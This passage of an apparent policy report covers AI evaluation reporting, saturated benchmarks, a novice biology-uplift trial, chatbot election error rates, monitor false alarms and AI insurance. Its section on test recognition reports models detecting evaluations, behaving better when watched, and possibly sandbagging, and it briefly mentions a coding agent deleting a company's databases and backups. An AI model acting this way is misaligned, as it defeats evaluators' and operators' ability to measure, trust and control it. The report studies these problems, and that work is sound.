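Under STREAM, the developer omits from the public report any details that would help an attacker, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. STREAM assesses the reporting and not the test, so a developer could answer all 28 questions well about a poor test.

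Government guidance is broader but covers less about how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 for technical staff who test language models. The draft has sections on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators also measure reliability. If one model always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and another has an 80% chance on every question, their accuracy is the same. But someone who can recognise a right answer could get the second model to solve every question by asking repeatedly.

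The International Network built its July guidance on the NIST draft. Under it, evaluators should record the company hosting the model, the reasoning effort, the state of the safeguards, any attempts to bypass them and each change made during elicitation. They should also keep full logs, look for leakage and cheating, and report any signs that the model recognised that it was being tested. But the guidance covers only automated tests and does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it without stating whether a score indicates a dangerous capability.

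Automated tests are also only one kind of evidence. In November 2026, NIST opened draft guidance on measuring uplift, the improvement that AI gives people over the tools they already have (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*). Comments are open until 22 February. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes how an organisation can design assessments for its own needs. A hospital could use it to test an assistant on its own paperwork, but the result would be hard to compare with another hospital's.

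All of these documents are voluntary. The European Code of Practice comes closer to an obligation because it requires signatories' evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity.

### What developers publish

Many developers still publish too little for these details to matter. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases.

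SemiAnalysis counted any specific result for a named model, including tests of toxicity, privacy and refusals, so the number with tests of dangerous abilities is probably smaller than 31. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber attacks, biology and loss of control, though the companies may have run tests privately. The count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and SemiAnalysis did not produce a matching figure for American developers. Leading American companies publish system cards for some of their major launches, but counting all their smaller releases would lower their percentage too.

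When developers do publish scores, they often leave out the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of them. The audit used shared databases, which may miss settings that a developer gave only in a system card, so the true gap could be narrower.

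An audit found that 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, so readers had no other score to check it against. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. This is good evidence that evaluation settings matter in practice, since the organisations were supposedly measuring the same thing.

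CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows that fuller reporting is practical. To measure how easily attackers could hijack the model when it acts as an agent, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set. The report gives error bars and the kinds of attack, and notes that Z.ai had published no agent security results of its own.

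### Tests that models have outgrown

GPQA, MATH and MMLU are already saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models, and much harder tests are becoming saturated too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench.

A perfect score gives only a minimum for what a model can do. If the next model also scores 100%, the results will show no change, even if the new model can break into well-defended systems that the old one couldn't. A saturated test is therefore useless for reassurance, but it still has some value as a warning, because a model that passes every exercise has at least the skill those exercises require.

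The details in STREAM's table will still be useful after the tests change. New tests keep appearing, such as Scale AI's DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US agencies judge models' chemistry risks (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). To keep results comparable over time, developers could run the old and new tests on the same few models during the changeover and publish both sets of scores.

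### Models that recognise a test

Replacing a saturated test mostly takes money and effort, but nobody has a dependable way to deal with models that recognise tests and behave differently during them.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, by telling the evaluators so or by refusing to answer. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models (Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*). Neo Research later put Claude 4.5 Opus at nearly 80%, the highest of any model it tested, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The two percentages come from different methods, so they aren't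 directly comparable.

Anthropic's prospectus for investors calls its models' potential awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Eastern Eye reports. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before release and concluded that the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, according to Transformer. Six days after publishing the model's system card, OpenAI expanded its limitations section to explain that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

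Recognising a test affects results most when the test measures behaviour, since a model can act well until the test ends. In capability tests, a model can't fake an ability it lacks, but it could hide one by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. High scores for dangerous abilities therefore remain trustworthy, but low scores need more supporting evidence. Mowshowitz wondered about sandbagging when GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. OpenAI still rated the model "High" for biological and chemical abilities, so the lower scores did not lead to weaker safeguards.

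The International Network's rule is to report test recognition whenever it appears explicitly in a model's output, and to discuss how it might have affected the results. The rule is worth adopting, but two developers' figures would be comparable only if they searched their models' reasoning in the same way. A model that stopped mentioning tests would also appear to have improved, even if it still recognised them.

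### From a score to a risk

To turn a capability into a risk, one has to multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. If help from a model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected number rises to 0.3 a year. If each successful attack would cost $200 million, the expected annual loss rises from $20 million to $60 million.

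A capability evaluation bears only on an attacker's chance of success, and usually on just part of that. Suppose an attacker has to make a plan (20% succeed), obtain materials (25%) and carry out the laboratory work (20%). The chance of completing all three steps is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1%. A model that raises the success rate for planning from 20% to 60% brings the total to 3%. Even a model that raised it to 100% would bring the total only to 5%, because the other two steps would still stop most attackers. A test of planning could therefore show large improvements in the model while the risk levelled off.

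The other quantities can change too. If the model encouraged ten more groups to try, the expected number of attacks would double again, to 0.6 a year. If safeguards denied help to half of all attackers, the average chance of success would be 2%. Police and intelligence agencies may know something about attempts, and a developer knows most about its safeguards, so neither can supply every number in the formula alone.

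### The trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can't observe real attacks, so they usually rely on expert judgement to estimate the probability of each step in an attack. A 2025 trial allows a rare check on that judgement, at least for the laboratory step.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

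The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

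Before the results came in, biology experts and people with a strong forecasting record had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Both predictions were much too high. In a chain with ten attempts, their figures would have given 2.7 successes with AI at the laboratory stage, while the trial's rate gives about 0.5. But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out their view that AI would more than double the success rate. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

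The pooled estimate can replace a guess in the hypothetical chain of attack steps. If AI multiplied the chance of success in the laboratory step by 1.4, the attacker's overall chance would rise from 3% to 4.2%. Over the plausible range of multipliers, the overall chance would be between 2.2% and 7.9%. An honest report would give that range and identify whether each figure came from a trial, experts or an assumption.

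Even that range is doubtful for current models. Most of the models in the trial date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case for frontier models. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have got more help. The models' wrong DNA sequences and reagents were a major obstacle in the trial, and current models make fewer mistakes.

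The trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, so developers can't wait for a study like this before every release. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got, which was a more sensitive measure than completion. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the steps. A shorter trial that used this measure could show a difference between two generations of models even if almost nobody in either group finished.

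## Reporting error rates

Capability evaluations test the most a model can do, but a hospital buying an assistant mainly wants to know how often it will get ordinary work wrong. A general-purpose model has an error rate only for a specified task, set of cases and rule for what counts as an error. The same chatbot might add up an invoice correctly almost every time and give voters the wrong deadline one time in ten. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the principle engineers use for machines, that a reliability claim is valid only with a defined failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence.

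### How often chatbots got voting questions wrong

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on real voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Across all questions, including those about candidates and polls, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear factual error or a misleading claim.

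Error rates differed widely between products. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. If all seven chatbots gave the same number of answers, those two made clear errors in about 13% of their answers and the other five in about 2%, so the 5.1% average is a poor estimate for either group.

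Other organisations got very different results. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of election answers from eight models, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. In May, Forum AI had found factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. The failure rate rose to 90% when Forum AI also counted bias and poor sources, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

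de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, describe a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in much more detail. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors at all in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI.

| Test | What it covered | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Common voter questions in three states | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
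| IFPG, October | All questions | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
| ISD, June | English questions on voting in ten states | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| IFPG, October | Questions on how to vote | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| ISD, June | English questions on voting in ten states | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, May | Election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
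| Forum AI, May | Election questions | Factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% |

Much of the spread in error rates comes from differences in what counts as an error. ISD's rate more than doubles when incomplete answers are included, and Forum AI's rises two and a half times when problems with bias and sourcing are. The choice of cases also affects the rate. ISD chose its ten states partly because they had recent rule changes or lawsuits, which made outdated answers more likely, so de la Fuente and colleagues warn against treating their results as a national estimate.

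Two error rates can also be similar by coincidence when they count different kinds of failure. In ISD's test, 36% of the answers from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 fell short, close to IFPG's one in three for Claude. But ISD's figure includes correct answers that left out something a voter needed, while IFPG's covers wrong or outdated answers.

### Testing the app or the model

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through a developer interface, which lets software send questions to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that its internal comparison of the interface with the website had produced similar results.

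Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024 Anthropic announced a trial of one such safeguard, a pop-up that would direct users who asked Claude about elections to a voting information site. A test through the developer interface would normally miss the pop-up. IFPG's comparison is better evidence than Anthropic's statement of what might have happened, but a published comparison would settle the matter. Testers could put the same few hundred questions to the app and the developer interface and report both error rates. Both matter because a county building its own helpline on the model wouldn't get the app's pop-up.

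### Errors in the marking

Before marking, ISD's researchers wrote a full answer to each voting question from official sources. An AI model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts decided how to classify each answer. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers in its May test.

A grader's mistakes matter most when real errors are uncommon. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and the grader correctly judges 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader will catch about 48 of the 50 real errors and wrongly mark down about 48 of the 950 correct answers. The reported error rate will be 9.5%, nearly double the true rate.

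The answer key can also be wrong. τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and earlier researchers found mistakes such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only the other 26, and the models' measured accuracy improved significantly.

### Confidence intervals

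Even with perfect marking, a test covers only some of the questions people might ask. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a reasonably large sample, the usual approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the error rate in the test and n is the number of independent cases. ISD asked each model 150 questions in English about how to vote. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell short on 16 of them (10.7%), which gives an interval of about 6% to 16%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell short on 24 (16%), with an interval of about 10% to 22%. The gap between the two could easily be due to chance. Meta's Muse Spark fell short on 58 (39%), and its gap with GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

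Larger tests can also fail to distinguish models with similar scores. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that a two-point difference on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. If two models each answer a different set of 2,000 questions and score around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points.

If a test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. The limit of 0.3% after 1,000 clean conversations comes from a simpler rule. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

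The rule gives a limit of about 0.75% for States United's 402 answers. But at least 79 of those answers were only lists of links, with no explanation to check, and excluding them raises the limit to at least 0.9%. States United also asked the same questions repeatedly, which reduces the number of independent cases. If a tester asks 30 questions ten times each and the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the 300 results contain only 30 independent cases, and the limit is about 10%.

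*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider range of similar questions. Repeating a fixed set of questions gives a better estimate of benchmark accuracy. Buyers usually care about generalized accuracy, and estimating that well takes more, different questions.

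### Errors over long tasks

An agent can fail at any step of a task, so a per-step error rate that looks negligible can make it fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 steps of a task succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 99.99% it is about 99%.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent, and an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each and fails 1% of the steps, or 1,000 in total. If the failures are scattered at random, about 370 tasks will have none. If they are concentrated in 100 hard tasks, with ten failures in each, 900 tasks will have none. Testers should therefore measure success on whole tasks rather than infer it from the error rate per step.

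Dependence between errors is more dangerous when one AI system checks another. Two systems that each miss 5% of errors will together miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% if they use the same model and miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents using the same model often fail together, and advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence.

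### Detecting rare events

Error rates can also mislead when a system looks for something rare. Suppose a hospital uses a monitor to find messages that leak patients' records, and one message in 10,000 contains a leak. The monitor catches 95% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages.

| In one million messages | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless messages | 999,900 | 9,999 |
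| All messages | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. The monitor is still useful, since staff can read about 1% of the messages and find 95% of the leaks. But a hospital that expected most alarms to be real would assign far too few staff to check them, and those staff might start to ignore the alarms.

If only one message in 10,000 should trigger an alarm, a monitor that never raises one is right 99.99% of the time. It therefore scores higher than a monitor that classifies 99% of messages correctly, even though it catches nothing. For rare events, developers should report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and how common the event was in the test. Buyers can then work out what share of alarms would be real at their own organisation, where the event may be rarer.

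### Severe errors

An average error rate counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose equally. Suppose one assistant makes 40 errors in 1,000 answers, one of them dangerous, and another makes 10, five of them dangerous. The second has the lower error rate, but a hospital might reasonably prefer the first, although the difference between one dangerous error and five could easily be chance. Testers can add cases in which dangerous errors are likely, such as questions about doses, but they should report those results separately because the cases don't represent ordinary use.

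IFPG made a similar distinction when it judged that errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Rabanser and colleagues measure how likely a violation is, such as an incorrect refund, and how severe it is. They leave both measures out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

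### Consistency across repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. They ran every task five times, then tried it with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all of them or none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always fails the same tasks therefore counts as consistent, which makes sense because users can learn not to give it those tasks.

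Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller ones often matched or beat larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording. The models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, they became no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, so confidence was a poor guide to which results a person should check.

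These findings come from two benchmarks, and τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. An AI model also judged the safety violations. Developers have released stronger models since, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

ISD's test shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. Utah voters must write a four-digit identification number on their postal ballots, but officials can check the signature if the number is missing. When ISD asked about this rule directly, ten of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check.

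### After a model update

Chatbots change often, so a user may get a different answer from the one they would have seen a week earlier. Researchers usually can't recover the old answers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models during the 2024 US election campaign and found that their answers shifted with updates and campaign events.

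States United found error rates of 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025, a few months before its error-free result. The fall is too large to be due to chance, but the second round covered three states instead of six, and Google began replacing some written answers with links halfway through. The products probably improved, but the test also became easier to pass.

An error rate applies to one version of a system at one time. Pan and colleagues propose retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its sources change. Testers would need more than 400 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had raised the error rate from 5% to 10%. They would need fewer if they asked both versions the same questions.

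### What a published error rate should state

The table lists the minimum to report about an error rate, with ISD's test of GPT-5.5 as an example. Estimating how many voters the chatbot misled would also require the number of people who asked it questions, because a test result doesn't measure how often errors occur in real-world use.

| What to state | ISD's test of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Product, version, settings and means of access | GPT-5.5 with default settings and web search, through a developer interface |
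| Date | June 2026 |
| Task | Answering voters' questions in English about how to vote |
| Cases and how testers chose them | 15 questions in each of ten states, which ISD chose partly for recent changes or disputes |
| Criterion of error | An answer that was not accurate, specific and clear |
| Marking | An AI model flagged problems, analysts decided, and ISD rechecked a sample |
| Errors, cases and interval | 16 of 150, or 10.7%; interval about 6% to 16% |
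| Severe errors | For all six models together, 12% of answers were inaccurate or outdated |
| Repeated runs | One run per question, so consistency is unknown |
| When to retest | After a change to the model, its search tool or the voting rules |

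## What insurers need in order to price AI risk

An insurer that knows how often an AI system makes mistakes still has to estimate how many of those mistakes will lead to claims and what each claim will cost. Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to cover a customer, on what terms and at what price. It starts with a multiplication:

expected loss = frequency × severity

Frequency is the number of claims an insurer expects in a year, and severity is the average cost of a claim. If a firm that uses an AI agent to manage customers' accounts has a 2% chance each year of an error that costs $500,000, the expected annual loss is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000. The insurer adds its own costs, such as brokers' commission and claims staff, which might come to $3,000 per policy. It also adds a margin for uncertainty, because it must hold capital for bad years and its shareholders want a return on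 that capital.

### One thousand firms, one model

If the insurer sells this policy to 1,000 firms whose errors are independent, it should expect about 20 claims a year, costing $10 million. The standard deviation for one policy is $500,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = $70,000. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of policies, so it is $70,000 × √1,000, or about $2.2 million. In the worst year out of 200, claims would come to about $16 million, which is $6 million above the average. If shareholders want 10% a year on that $6 million, the margin is $600 per policy and the premium is $13,600.

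Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and the errors happen only when the model fails for all of them at once. On average, the insurer would pay nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $500 million in the other. The average yearly payout is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is about $70 million. The insurer needs to hold $490 million above the average, which costs $49 million a year, or $49,000 per policy. The premium rises to $62,000, and few firms would pay that to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

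Most real risks are only partly shared, but even a small shared part can make an insurer's total losses much more variable. If a tenth of each firm's 2% risk came from a failure that hit every firm at once, the standard deviation would be about $22 million, ten times what it would be if the risks were independent. Such a failure would happen about once in 500 years, so an insurer that prepared only for the worst year in 200 would hold almost no extra capital for it.

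The AI market is concentrated enough to make this a practical problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If the 1,000 firms were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall only from $70 million to about $40 million. Buying from different software vendors doesn't help if the vendors use the same underlying model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out about insurers' own systems. If an insurer uses the same model to read claim documents, a failure might also leave it unable to process the claims.

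An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They identified dependence on a few models as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI, since insurers have dealt with most of the other obstacles before.

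### The facts that change the price

Most of the information an underwriter needs comes from the firm using the AI, because a developer's system card can't show what a customer has allowed an agent to do.

| What the firm discloses | Why the insurer needs it | Part of the price it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | To add up how many of its policies depend on the same model | Margin for uncertainty |
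| Version changes | To know whether earlier tests and claims still describe the system | Frequency |
| Autonomy | To know whether the agent recommends or acts, and what a person must approve | Frequency and severity |
| Spending limits | To work out the most an agent could lose before someone stops it | Severity |
| Incident history, with amount of use | To estimate how often errors lead to losses | Frequency and severity |
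| Shared dependencies | To find common cloud hosts, data sources and agent software | Margin for uncertainty |

A common framework could already require firms to state an AI model's provider and version, since both are easy to report. They also affect whether a policy pays, because some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A firm whose supplier replaces the model mid-year might lose its cover without noticing.

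Spending limits need to be reported together with how long a problem could go unnoticed. An agent that can make 100 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each could lose $500,000 in an hour, but $12 million if nobody notices for a day.

### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers usually estimate claim frequency from past claims, and there are few for AI. Even if the technology stayed the same, an insurer would need about 19,000 policy-years of data to estimate a 2% claim rate to within a tenth of its value at the 95% confidence level. An insurer with 1,000 policies would take 19 years to collect that much data, but 19 insurers of that size could collect it in one year if they pooled their records in the same format.

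Trout and colleagues describe a three-decade learning curve in cyber insurance, during which insurers kept incident data to themselves and used incompatible policy wording. Major insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Even now, insurance pays for 28% of losses in the average breach at a business with cyber cover.

AI claims data will also go out of date faster. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that continued, three years of claims would span nine doublings, and the oldest claims would involve agents that could do very little compared with the newest.

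One proposal is to use tests in place of some of the missing loss history. Its formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts the result for the type of system, the sector and the risk of correlated losses, and adds a profit margin. Ordinary data breaches and bad financial advice give a rough idea of severity, since such errors cost much the same whether a person or an AI makes them. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system, shows how bad the worst failures could be. Performance tests supply the probability, and usage records from model providers supply the exposure.

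A test estimates how often an AI system makes errors, but an insurer also needs to know how often those errors lead to claims. If an assistant answers 100,000 questions about refunds in a year, gets 1% wrong, and one in 200 wrong answers leads to a claim, the insurer would receive five claims. The test provides only the 1% figure, so the insurer needs claims data to learn what share of errors customers notice and pursue. The test result can also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested or if real customers ask different questions.

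Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well with little data. Nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. This supports using expert judgement, but such judgement may be less reliable for AI because models change over months rather than decades, as reactor designs do.

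### Exclusions for generative AI

Most of the AI risk that insurers now carry is in policies that don't mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. Aon puts the share at more than 90%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An insurer with silent cover may have to pay for AI errors without having charged for the risk.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, such as defamation, that arise out of generative AI. Another removes only the advertising claims, and the third applies to injuries and damage from products and completed work. Joe Lam, who helped write them at ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Insurance Journal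 (2026) that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some customers at all.

The words "arising out of" could make an AI exclusion very broad. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate might find that the exclusion applied to a later claim about the job. Rosanes also reports that insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force.

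Those figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and the insurer AIG says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Lam didn't know how many insurers were using the exclusions, and Bloomberg Law described their rollout as limited in November. To measure the gap, regulators should ask insurers how many policies contain an exclusion.

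The insurer Berkley offers an "absolute" exclusion for almost any use of AI in policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere. Marsh represents the buyers, so its opposition was predictable, but an insurer would lose business if Marsh's clients left. Trout and colleagues object that exclusions stop unpriced losses but also leave the insurer with no way to learn about the risk.

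Even a policy without an AI exclusion may not pay for losses caused by an AI agent. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. Cyber policies are usually written for attacks by an intruder, so they might not apply to a case like this. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), written after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, suggests that a victim's cyber policy may well cover such an attack. The company running the agents would have more difficulty claiming, because its liability cover generally requires someone to have done something wrong.

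### Specialist policies and certificates

Other insurers have started to sell cover that names AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. In January, Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million for losses that include false outputs, agents' mistakes and data leaks. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC has added AI cover to its intellectual property policy. Cyber insurers also add AI cover to existing policies, sometimes with a lower limit, so a firm with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

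The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to certification under its standard, AIUC-1, which requires outside auditors to check a company's controls and AIUC to test the company's agents repeatedly. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the voice company ElevenLabs obtained the first such policy in February, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The coding platform Lovable followed in August, with underwriting from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) calls Lovable the first coding agent platform to be certified.

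A system that passed 5,000 independent tests without an error could still fail as often as 600 times in a million conversations, by the 3 ÷ n rule. The limit would be higher if many of the tests were variations on the same attack.

Trout and colleagues find that, of the standards they compare, only AIUC-1 sets benchmarks that a system must meet. AIUC led that report, and its co-authors took no position on whether AIUC-1 was better. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry regard AIUC's warnings about AI losses as overblown and part of a campaign to sell insurance. The insurers that back AIUC's policies would lose money if certified products failed often, which gives them a reason to check the tests. But AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and issues the certificate, so an insurer should see the test results as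 well as the certificate.

### The submission to the Financial Stability Board

In July AIUC responded to the Financial Stability Board's consultation on how financial institutions should adopt AI. Its *Response to Consultation* proposes indicators of exposure that each institution could record for an AI agent. They include the maximum value and speed of the agent's transactions, how many records it can access, which providers it depends on, how many other institutions use the same model or platform, and how long staff would need to detect and reverse an error.

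An insurer could use all of these except the number of other institutions sharing a model. A single bank can't count those institutions, but a regulator could if every bank reported its provider in the same way.

AIUC also asks for a common minimum classification of incidents and near misses, by source, type of failure, consequence and the control that limited the loss. It lists changes that should lead an institution to reassess an agent, such as a new model version, new tools, wider permissions or a higher spending limit. It argues that a provider's system card can't show whether a bank has configured an agent safely. This argument is sound, but AIUC has a commercial interest in it because it certifies deployed agents.

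AIUC declares its commercial interest in outside assurance and asks the board not to require any particular certificate. It even warns that relying on a few assurance providers could cause "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed a weakness, every insurer that relied on them would underprice the same risk, just as assuming independence led to underpricing in the 1,000-firm example.

### Anthropic's own cover

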